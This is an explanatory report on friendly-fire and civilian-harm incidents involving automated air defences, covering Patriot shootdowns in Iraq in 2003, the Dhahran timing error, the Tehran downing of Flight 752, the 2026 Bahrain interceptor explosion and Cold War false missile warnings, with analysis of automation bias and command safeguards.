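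In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

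The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by how they flew and partly by their failure to answer IFF. Its criteria were very broad because the designers had based them on the many such missiles available around the world. A Tornado descending towards its base met these criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

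A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode of IFF, would still have prevented the hostile label. But the Tornado's IFF set had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the set before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it replied to any challenge during the mission. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew did not know theirs had failed. The inquiry rejected early rumours that the airmen had left the set off. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but loading them would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled both modes.

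The crew also had little chance to learn about the aircraft from anyone else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider view of the air traffic would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

The sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. They may be timing from different points, since a track can appear on the screen well before a crew must act on its label. In a minute, a crew used to doubting the computer could have called the next battery or waited. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have changed the label as the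 Tornado's path changed. In under ten seconds, only better criteria or a working IFF set would have helped.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the transponder, the part of the IFF set that sends the reply. It found that the crew had fired within the rules in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to the Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: its criteria, its rules of engagement, its crews' training and firing doctrine, its IFF procedures and the battery's isolation. The transponder explains why the computer's label went uncorrected, but not why the computer mistook a descending jet for a missile.

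### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. A Central Command spokesman told Fox News that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board reported that the battery had been mistaken for an enemy one.

The crew of a Patriot battery had left it on automatic while they took cover, and the system mistook an F-16 for an enemy, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). A human is supposed to supervise automatic mode and be able to override it, but nobody was at the controls. An Army lessons-learned briefing later recommended operating Patriot manually and making every effort to avoid batteries working on their own.

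The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that several other crews had to release chaff, strips of material that confuse radar, and manoeuvre hard when a Patriot radar locked on to them, while calling radar planes to get the battery to break its lock. The number of aircraft Patriot shot down therefore understates the danger it posed to friendly crews.

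### The order that released a missile

After the Tornado shootdown, some units put their launchers on standby. Their batteries stayed in automatic mode so they could respond quickly enough to ballistic missiles, but the computer could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second check before each shot, but the second fatal shootdown happened with this safeguard in place.

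Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The sequence below combines Hawley's and Riggs's accounts with Central Command's findings, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

1. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi ballistic missile to the battalion command post, which also labelled the track a missile.
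2. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile. Its computer predicted that the missile would land on the battery itself.
3. The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at the command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley says he meant only to prepare.
4. The second battery was in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and its computer already had a target. Bringing the launchers to ready removed the only thing stopping it, and it fired two missiles.
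5. The missiles were PAC-3s, a type that destroys its target by hitting it. As they approached the place where the ballistic missile should have been, their own seekers searched for it, found White's jet instead and killed him.

The tactical director either did not know that the battery was in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. His order to get ready would have been a sensible precaution with most weapons, since the crew could prepare while someone checked an uncertain target. The safeguard required a human action between the target's classification and the launch, but the officer intended that action only as preparation, and in automatic mode it caused the computer to fire before anyone could check the target.

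Other accounts suggest a more deliberate decision. According to Central Command's summary, the command post ordered the launch. A Center for Naval Analyses study, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, found that an operator approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". These accounts are partly compatible, because an order to bring the launchers to ready was in effect an order to fire, whatever the officer intended. The battalion's electronic data recorders were not working, according to Riggs, so the evidence for the officer's intention is Hawley's account, which draws on the Army's inquiry and conversations with people who took part in it.

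An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight, and Central Command later said nobody would be disciplined.

### Why several radars agreed

Central Command found that each new report made the soldiers more certain that they were seeing a missile. Whether their growing certainty was justified depends on what caused the false track. Suppose, for illustration, that each radar mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If two radars make this mistake independently, both will be wrong about only one aircraft in a million, so a second report is powerful evidence. If the same disturbance causes both mistakes, the radars will be wrong together about one aircraft in 1,000, and the second report adds nothing. Crews in 2003 had reason to suspect a shared cause.

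Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. The Army's own history of the war also listed electronic clutter as a possible factor, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, suggested more specifically that similar radars tracking the same aircraft could create "ghosts". A radar calculates distance from the delay between sending a pulse and receiving its echo, so if it picks up an echo of another battery's pulse, it measures the wrong delay and shows a target where there is none. If Postol was right, placing more Patriots close together produced more false missiles and more apparent confirmation of them.

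Postol also told MIT Technology Review (*Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005) that he thought the interceptors' homing was at fault, because the interceptors had swerved towards aircraft on very different paths from the missiles they were meant to hit. Raytheon replied by citing the Defense Science Board's findings about problems beyond Patriot.

About 100 miles further south, another battery had more time. Its screens had also begun to show the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and it too had orders to launch. Riggs's Army sources told him that its officers waited to check the flight data and held fire. A tab on the console showed whether a target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, so the check was simple. The battery that fired had the same tab, but it launched its missiles before anyone could look at the data.

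The next day, that battery's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft, in which case the crew's distrust saved lives. Doing nothing would have been disastrous if one of the missiles had been real.

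### What the investigators found

The Defense Science Board was not surprised that Mode 4 of IFF had "performed very poorly", since it had done so in many training exercises, but was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. The Army briefing reported by Government Executive partly explains the poor performance. In earlier tests, so many stations challenged the same aircraft that the aircraft's transponders jammed. IFF could therefore fail even when every set was working, and crowded skies made failure more likely.

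Links between Patriot, radar planes and Aegis ships were also too weak to share and match tracks reliably. The board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone", and sometimes even its connection to battalion headquarters was poor. The board also criticised the largely automatic operating protocol, which was designed for heavy missile attacks. That month there were nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition sorties. With some 60 Patriot units tracking aircraft, there were perhaps millions of chances to mislabel a friendly one. The board recommended fixing IFF, setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control.

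Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air-defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how Patriot crews had developed what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team interviewed people, watched crews train and read the inquiry reports. It found that designers had automated what they could and left operators to "take care of" the rest, without establishing whether people could do it. Tests had repeatedly shown Patriot mislabelling aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. Crews instead learned a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

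The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills", which prepared soldiers to carry out a procedure quickly but not to notice when it was the wrong one. Hawley calls the result automation bias, but puts most of the blame on the people who designed the system and ran the training rather than on the crews, who did what they had learned to do.

His team measured friendly hits as a share of engagements. American Patriots made 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Across 41,000 sorties, that is about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties. The rate per sortie matters to a pilot deciding whether to fly, but the share of engagements is closer to what a crew needs to know when the computer prompts it to fire. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only two cases.

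In 1992, after reviewing research on automation, Hawley concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using Patriot's automatic mode, and he wrote a paper saying so. He failed to persuade the people developing the system and its training. Twelve years later, a warrant officer who had worked on the inquiry told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". This account is Hawley's own, and the version of the paper that he and colleagues published in 2005 also discusses the Iraq shootdowns, so it can't show exactly what he had foreseen. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about operator control and training. Hawley also criticises specialists in his own profession, who assessed Patriot for 20 years but focused on matters such as controls and displays and failed to warn about the operators' changing job.

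### What the automation was for

Patriot did its main job in Iraq, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. The Army claimed all nine as successes in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The board said the attacking ballistic missiles caused no deaths or damage among coalition forces.

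Iraq fired at least 23 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association, and Patriot shot down none of the cruise missiles, which fly low and can look like aircraft. Postol told the Los Angeles Times that he would believe the Army's figures only if he saw the data. He also said the missiles Iraq fired in 2003 were far easier to hit than Scuds. The board agreed that they were relatively slow but thought their short range made them fairly demanding targets.

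Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, a short-range Iraqi rocket, which left little time for a person to help. If ten arrived together, an operator handling them one by one would have nine seconds for each, including the time the radar needed to find them. Hawley accepts that a massed attack calls for a high level of automation. He also warns that operators can trust the machine too little and get in its way, the opposite of the mistake made in 2003.

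A missed attack can kill far more people than a mistaken shot. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never engaged it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

After first detecting a possible Scud, Patriot calculated where it should appear next and examined only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The calculation used the missile's speed and the time since the computer had started. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and converting the count into a form the computer could use lost about one part in a million. The error grew for as long as the computer stayed on:

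| Hours running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot's designers expected it to run for only a few hours before being moved. After about 20 hours of continuous running, a Scud would be outside the range gate, the area where the radar searched for the target, and Patriot could no longer track it. The battery at Dhahran in 1991 had been on for more than 100 hours.

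Two weeks earlier, Israeli data had shown the gate drifting after eight hours. The Army wrote a correction but assumed that its own crews did not run the system for that long. On 21 February it warned them about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have cleared the error. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Israelis had found the fault because they used data recorders, which American commanders had refused to attach for fear that the recorders would shut the system down.

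Dhahran is a strong argument for having a missile defence that works, but it is a weaker argument for letting the computer fire without human approval. The system never formed a usable track of the Scud, so an operator would have had nothing to approve. Here too, the crew could have helped by questioning whether a system built to run for hours was still accurate after four days.

### Out of the fight

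After White's death the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without an Air Force controller's specific approval for each shot. Since a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for that, Hawley thinks the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". The batteries launched nothing more during the invasion. "Luckily", he writes, no more ballistic missiles arrived, so the coalition suffered no harm from the restriction. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot's shots.

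Engineers later replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe, described in Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, the launchers stay ready, but the operator must explicitly approve each engagement. This fixes the fault in the standby arrangement by separating preparing to fire from agreeing to fire. The Army also added satellite radio links to battalion command posts and improved the software that classifies tracks.

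The Army also tried out a larger battalion fire-control centre, similar to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser, so that firing decisions would no longer rest with two people in a van. Having more people and screens had not prevented the shooting down of Flight 655, but it would at least give Patriot crews a wider view. Hawley found that friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of the centre and new software. The test crews' training had gone badly, so the test is weak evidence of how well the new equipment would work in expert hands.

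The Army also changed its rules. According to Brookings, an Army manual now allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The rule should protect aircraft that the computer classifies correctly, but by itself it would not have protected the Tornado, which was labelled an anti-radiation missile, or the F/A-18, which was labelled a ballistic missile. Protecting aircraft like these requires better classification, a working IFF set or a person who questions the label.

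Crews now learn that the system can be wrong. They train on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to query the computer about its labels. Hawley's team showed a Patriot unit a course built around difficult cases and expert coaching, with good results. The Army made the extra training equipment available but largely kept its existing teaching methods. The Pentagon's testing director, J. Michael Gilmore, later warned that operating the increasingly complex system took more expertise than Army training provided.

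Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer and that the Army moved soldiers on before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley was concerned with mislabelled tracks. People on the ground in Bahrain faced a different danger in March 2026, when a Patriot interceptor was probably involved in an explosion that damaged homes, according to *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* by Lewis, Duitsman and Lair.

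## Civilians harmed by the air defences above them: Tehran 2020 and Bahrain 2026

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit stationed near Tehran to defend the city shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard, most of them Iranians and Canadians. On 9 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, an explosion over a neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. One of the American Patriot interceptors defending Bahrain probably caused most of the damage.

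### A launcher that had lost north

Five days before the Tehran shootdown, an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. At about 2 a.m. on 8 January, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected the Americans to strike back, so the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that defends Iran's system of government, stationed mobile launchers around the capital. One was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles.

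The Tor's computer marks a radar contact as a target if it meets set criteria, but the operator has to identify it. Under the Guards' rules, he also needed an order from a coordination centre before he could fire. The rules therefore required two people to take part in the decision to fire, one of them over a communications link.

Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board published its final report in March 2021. Global Affairs Canada replied three months later with *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), produced by a Forensic Team of officials who also had classified intelligence. According to the Iranian investigators, the launcher's crew moved it 100 metres at 4:54 a.m., and its direction system was wrong by 105 degrees from then on. Binnie noted in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* that the investigators' interim report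 had put the error at 107 degrees.

A mobile radar measures direction relative to its vehicle, and the computer uses the vehicle's heading to convert this into a compass direction. If the heading is wrong, everything on the screen rotates around the launcher by the same angle, while distances stay correct. Tehran's international airport lay south-east of the launcher, at a bearing of very roughly 135 degrees. The 105-degree heading error changed this to about 240 degrees, which is south-west, towards Iraq, and turned the airliner's north-westerly course into a north-easterly one. An aircraft climbing out of Tehran's airport therefore looked like something flying in from Iraq towards the capital, as an American cruise missile might.

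The error also made any aircraft on the radar more likely to be an airliner, without the operator knowing. Launcher crews usually watch an assigned sector of sky. If this crew's sector faced Iraq, its radar was actually pointing towards the airport, where nearly every aircraft was an airliner. Experts consulted for the Forensic Team's *Operator Action #2*, a chapter of the Canadian report, thought the operator might have become fixated on that sector and overlooked signs that he was watching a passenger jet.

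Some signs that Flight 752 was an airliner were still available. A wrong heading does not affect an aircraft's speed or rate of climb, and Flight 752 was climbing normally, though the Forensic Team did not know how precisely this Tor displayed altitude. The airliner's transponder was also working, but Russian IFF sets may send their challenges on a radio band that airliners do not answer. If so, the Tor would have received no reply from any airliner. The vehicle may also have had a television camera that could pick up the aircraft's flashing lights, although it was dark and the glow near the horizon could have interfered. Some countries with older launchers mark the civilian air lanes on the radar screen by hand. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the operator tried any of these methods.

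### Forty-three seconds

The times below come from Iran's investigators, and the Canadian team found nothing to make it doubt them.

| Local time | Event | Seconds elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 6:13:56 | The operator starts analysing the target and classifies it as a threat | 0 |
| 6:14:19 | He tries to report it to the coordination centre | 23 |
| 6:14:39 | He fires the first missile | 43 |
| 6:14:56 | The missile explodes near the aircraft | 60 |
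| 6:15:09 | He fires the second missile | 73 |
| 6:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground | 267 |

Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, told the press that the operator had ten seconds to decide. The investigators' timeline shows that he had 43 seconds, including 20 after he tried to report the target. That is still very little time to identify an aircraft, but the rules did not require him to do it alone. *B738, vicinity Tehran Iran, 2020*, an account of the accident, quotes the procedure, under which operators who cannot reach the centre and receive no command "are not authorised to fire".

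His message was not in the centre's recordings, and the Canadian team could not confirm that he had sent one. Hajizadeh suggested that the network was either clogged or jammed. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming and thought it more likely that the network or the people handling the messages were overloaded. Whatever the reason, a system with a human in the loop should have stopped at that point. This one fired because the rules required a second approval but the launcher worked without it.

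Air-defence crews commonly launch two missiles and then check the result. According to the Forensic Team, this operator seems to have fired once, seen that the target was still flying, and fired again. He apparently used the 13 seconds between the first explosion and the second launch to check whether he had destroyed the target, not whether it was hostile. Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* noted that the Iranian investigators thought the second missile probably did not affect the aircraft. The pilots survived the first explosion and tried to regain control. Security-camera footage appears to show the burning aircraft turning back towards the airport.

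### One operator or a failed command

Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, then blamed "human error". Their investigators listed four failures: the misaligned launcher, the lost message, the misidentification and the unauthorised launch. "If each had not arisen, the aircraft would not have been targeted," they wrote in the interim report, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Iran says misaligned missile battery led to downing of Ukrainian passenger jet*. All but the lost message were the launcher crew's mistakes. The investigators treated the rest of the military's conduct as outside their remit.

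The Canadian team agreed with more of this than the two governments' political dispute suggests. It found nothing to contradict the claims that the operator mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without permission, and no evidence that anyone had ordered or planned the shootdown. But it disagreed about why nobody had caught his mistakes, and thought the command post directly above the launcher in the chain of command should have noticed an error as large as 105 degrees.

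Its main evidence was the other air traffic that day. Nine flights had left the airport before Flight 752, four of them after the launcher's reported move. On a misaligned screen, each would have appeared in the wrong part of the sky. If the operator had followed procedure and reported them, his superiors would have had several chances to compare his reports with the flights they knew about.

That argument works only if the launcher was switched on when the four earlier flights left. Iran's investigators said it was on standby until 6:07, and the last of those flights had left at 5:39. If they were right, Flight 752 was the first departure that the misaligned radar could have tracked, and there were no earlier mistakes to notice. The Canadians didn't believe it. Hajizadeh had described units on the highest alert, whose fingers "were hovering over buttons to fire", and a crew in that state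 would hardly leave its radar off for over an hour.

They also doubted that a 100-metre move had caused the error. The Forensic Team's *Operator Action #1* explains that a Tor can end up misaligned with north when a crew shuts it down to carry it on a trailer and then fails to realign it. The crew would probably have driven it such a short distance, and driving does not normally require realignment. If the error dated from the launcher's arrival at around midnight, the crew had missed it for six hours. The launcher's recorders might settle both questions, but Iran did not give the team access to them.

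Even if the Iranian account is entirely true, part of the military knew about this flight. Iran's one precaution for departures from Tehran was to require military approval for each. Air traffic controllers asked for approval at 5:52, and Flight 752 had clearance to start its engines by 5:55, 17 minutes before it took off. The military's coordination office also had civilian radar data for the flight. Such approval does little to protect an airliner unless the missile operators are told about it, and the Forensic Team's *Command and Control Failures* could not establish whether any of this information reached the launcher.

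Neither government was neutral. Iran was investigating its own armed forces. Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations, and its team relied partly on intelligence that outsiders cannot check and partly on what a competent military ought to have done. Canada's Transportation Safety Board was more cautious. In *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, Fox and Van Themsche (2021), the board's chair and its director of air investigations, called the Iranian sequence of events plausible but said Iran had offered no evidence for it. They also complained that Iran's report left out the operator's training and supervision, without which nobody could tell whether the same thing might happen again.

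A Tehran military court followed the Iranian account in April 2023 and sentenced the launcher's commander to 13 years in prison, ten of them enforceable, and nine others to between one and three years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran court issues sentences downing Ukraine flight PS752* (2023). The judiciary's news site said the commander had fired "contrary to orders", as quoted in Al-Monitor's *Iran court jails 10 troops over 2020 Ukraine jet downing* (2023). Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which are pursuing Iran jointly over the shootdown, called the trials a sham.

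### The airport that stayed open

The operator had less than a minute to decide, but the officials who could have closed the airport had about four hours between Iran's missile attack and Flight 752's departure. Before the attack, the military had rated the risk of misidentifying an airliner as very high for flights crossing the Iraqi border, high on four air routes near it, and low for departures from Tehran. Controllers stopped using the four routes at about 5:15 but kept Tehran's airport open.

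The Iranian investigators justified the difference by saying that controllers would not have time to redirect aircraft near the border once an American attack began. The Canadian team replied that nobody could predict the timing or targets of an attack on Tehran either. The Iranian investigators also focused on where American missiles would come from, although the danger to Flight 752 was an Iranian launcher near the airport.

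Iran published no warning to pilots until 9:19, three hours after the crash. The US aviation regulator had barred American airlines from Tehran's airspace at 3:40, citing the risk of "miscalculation or misidentification", but the Ukrainian airline was not on the regulator's distribution list. Iran's military later reassessed the risk, taking the shootdown into account, and again concluded that Flight 752 had been safe to fly.

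Closing the airport would have protected the passengers no matter how badly the launcher's crew performed. It would also have meant that a larger share of what the crew detected was a real threat, and that a mistaken shot was less likely to kill anyone. A closure takes time to work, because aircraft already on their way have to land or divert, and 21 flights had arrived in Tehran that morning. But Iran halted traffic after the crash, so it could have done so before.

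Iran was not unusual in keeping its airports open, as governments at war have reasons to do so. Fox and Van Themsche recalled that after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Dutch investigators warned that states in armed conflict "will not implement restrictions for their airspace on their own initiative".

### Who should have stopped the flight

An airline can refuse to fly even if the state won't close its airspace, and Canadian courts have held Ukraine International Airlines to that duty. The airline argued that other carriers were flying, that the governments concerned allowed it and that nobody could have foreseen the shootdown, according to Polyzogopoulos (2025) in *Court of Appeal Summaries (August 11*. An Ontario judge found the airline negligent for letting the flight leave, and the province's appeal court unanimously agreed in August 2025,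 Schofield (2025) reported in *Ontario Court of Appeal upholds unlimited liability in 2020 Ukraine International Airlines*. The airline therefore faces claims with no upper limit.

The ruling can be reconciled with the Forensic Team's view that the airline and pilots very likely knew little about the military activity around Tehran. The trial judge faulted the airline for failing to assess the risk properly, and not knowing about that activity is a poor defence against such a finding. The threat of unlimited damages gives other airlines a strong reason to ask more questions before they fly near a conflict.

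Global Affairs Canada's *Canada’s response to Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 tragedy* describes the four governments' two cases against Iran itself. In July 2023 they went to the International Court of Justice under a 1971 treaty against attacks on civil aviation. Iran challenged the court's jurisdiction in January 2025, and the governments replied that May. In January 2024 they brought a complaint to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, over the use of weapons against a civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's council accepted the case in March 2025, but Iran appealed to the court, which put the ICAO case on hold. The four governments answered the appeal on 27 March 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026).

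In its appeal application to the International Court of Justice (2025), Iran accepted that its military had shot down the aircraft "in error during a period of heightened military alert". The dispute is therefore about responsibility for the error and which body may decide it.

ICAO has changed its rules on accident investigations to deal with conflicts of interest, such as when a state investigates a shootdown by its own forces. The change takes effect on 23 November 2028, according to PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*, a chronology by the victims' families. A more independent inquiry into the loss of Flight 752 might have obtained the launcher's recordings.

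### The explosion over Sitra

The explosion in Bahrain happened early in the morning over Mahazza, a neighbourhood on the island of Sitra. The US military said that an Iranian drone had struck a residential area, and its Central Command denied reports in Russian and Iranian media that a Patriot missile had gone astray and hit homes. On 21 March Bahrain's government gave a different account, telling Landay, Pell and El Dahan (2026, *Bahrain cites Patriot interception in March 9 Iranian drone incident*) that a Patriot had intercepted an Iranian drone in the air and saved lives by preventing it from hitting the neighbourhood.

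Lewis and colleagues at the Middlebury Institute examined videos, photographs and satellite images of the event. One video, filmed near a Patriot battery at Riffa, shows an interceptor flying unusually low and passing behind a building, followed 1.3 seconds later by a flash. The researchers worked out where the video was filmed by matching buildings in it to a map. They attributed the battery to the United States because it had been there since at least 2009, long before Bahrain received its own Patriots, and because it resembled American sites elsewhere in the Gulf.

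Next they worked out how high the interceptor was. The top of the building stood 2 degrees above the camera's horizontal, and the interceptor was between 5,400 and 6,100 metres away when it disappeared, depending on which launcher had fired it. Its height above the camera was therefore

distance × tan 2° ≈ 190 to 210 metres

The camera was about 40 metres above sea level. Including that height and a small correction for the curve of the Earth puts the interceptor at roughly 240 metres. It was descending, so it must have been lower at the moment of the flash.

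The damaged homes were another 1,000 to 1,700 metres along the interceptor's path. At the researchers' estimated speed of 1.1 to 1.3 kilometres a second, it would have covered 1,400 to 1,700 metres before the flash. This puts it over or near the neighbourhood at that moment, give or take several hundred metres. The calculation alone cannot show that the interceptor was what exploded.

The damage is better evidence on that point. A Shahed-136, the type of Iranian drone the researchers considered, usually explodes on impact, but they found no crater. The damage was spread over several streets, as though the explosion had happened above the roofs, and fragments had torn through the wall of a house about 120 metres further along the interceptor's line of flight. The older PAC-2 Patriot interceptor carries a large warhead that throws out metal fragments, whereas the newer PAC-3 has only a very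 small one. The researchers estimated that a PAC-2 holds around 50 kilograms of explosive, about the weight of a Shahed's whole warhead, so the pattern of damage is more informative than the amount.

They had moderate-to-high confidence that an American interceptor was passing over the neighbourhood when the explosion happened, and concluded from the damage and the lack of drone debris that the interceptor had caused most of it. They considered four explanations:

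| Explanation | Evidence for or against | What might have protected the homes |
|---|---|---|
| The crew fired two interceptors at one target and the second malfunctioned | Patriot crews often fired in pairs during this war, and the exhaust trail of an earlier interceptor rose much more steeply | Fewer interceptors fired, or launch sites with no homes under the flight path |
| The interceptor hit a real drone low over the houses | Bahrain's account, but the researchers knew of no drone debris | A limit on low interceptions over homes |
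| The crew fired at a false radar return | Would explain the low flight path and missing debris | Better identification, or the same limit |
| The interceptor missed and fell into the sea, and the drone exploded by itself | Requires the drone to explode in mid-air just as the interceptor passed, with its fragments following the interceptor's path | A successful interception further from the homes |

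Lewis and colleagues thought a malfunction was the most likely explanation. Better identification would have helped in Bahrain only if the radar return was false. If the crew was right about the target, as it may have been, the neighbourhood would still have suffered. In Tehran, correctly identifying the aircraft would have saved everyone aboard.

Whether the interception saved lives, as Bahrain claims, depends on where the drone was heading. If it was about to hit a crowded building, an explosion in the air may well have been the lesser harm, even with 32 people injured. But if it was heading for a military target, the interception moved the danger to people's homes. The researchers called such a low shot over houses irresponsible because they thought the interceptor put residents at as much risk as the drone did.

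### What could have protected people on the ground and in the air

Closing the airspace would have saved the passengers in Tehran, but it could not protect people asleep in Sitra. ICAO's council noted that airspace closures and suspended routes disrupted flights around the world during the 2026 war, according to PortCalls' *ICAO condemns Iran for violating Gulf states’ airspace*. Airlines can reroute or ground aircraft. A neighbourhood cannot move, so its residents depend on shelter, on where the military puts its launchers and on what the crews agree not to do.

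Checking the Tor's alignment would have been much easier than closing an airport. The crew could have looked on the launcher's screen for an airliner whose position the controllers knew, and an error of 105 degrees would have been obvious. Even if the radar came on only at 6:07, an Iranian airliner was approaching Tehran at about that time, and its pilot later reported seeing the missiles. The check would have needed a working link between the launcher and somebody with civilian radar data, which may have been missing.

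The operator in Tehran broke an existing rule requiring clearance to fire. A stronger safeguard, a lock that only the coordination centre could open, would have prevented both launches, but in a real attack a congested network would have left the launcher useless. Patriot units had a similar problem in 2003, when they needed outside approval for each shot. A compromise would be to lock only launchers near an open airport, where mistakes are most likely to kill civilians, and to unlock them once the airport has closed.

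A minimum height for interceptions over homes would have ruled out a deliberate low shot in Bahrain. But attackers could exploit the limit by flying below it, and it would not stop an interceptor from veering off course after launch. The risk from malfunctions depends more on how many interceptors are fired. If each independently has an 80% chance of hitting, firing two at once instead of one reduces the chance of missing the target from 20% to 4%, but doubles the number that could come down on a neighbourhood. Firing the second only if the first misses also gives a 4% chance of missing, but uses an average of 1.2 interceptors per target. A crew may have time to do this against a slow drone, but usually won't against a ballistic missile.

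## False warnings of missile attack, 1979 to 2018

In 1979 and 1980 American computers repeatedly gave false warnings of Soviet missile attacks, and in 1983 Soviet satellites gave a false warning of an American one. Each time, officers recognised the warning as false before anyone launched a nuclear weapon. They had minutes rather than seconds to decide, and the Americans could also check sensors that the fault had not affected. In January 2018 a false alert in Hawaii went straight to the public, and the state took 38 minutes to correct it.

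### Two kinds of sensor and three kinds of conference

The United States watched for missiles with infrared satellites, which detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars, which then tracked the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, described this pairing as a critical feature of the design. Something hot on the ground can look like a missile in satellite data, and space debris can look like one on radar, but the same object is unlikely to cause both errors. The Patriot batteries in Iraq lacked this protection because their radars were all of one type.

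Data from every sensor went to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, to a command post in the Pentagon, and to the Pentagon's backup in Maryland. All three also received data directly from the satellites and from some of the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with the data from those sensors.

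A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, but one from a submarine could take far less. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, got a call about it at four in the morning and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

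When the data were ambiguous, the four command posts conferred by telephone. There were three levels of conference, and Hart and Goldwater counted how often each took place:

| Conference | Who joined | Held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display | Duty officers at the four posts | 3,850 |
| Threat Assessment | Senior officers, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
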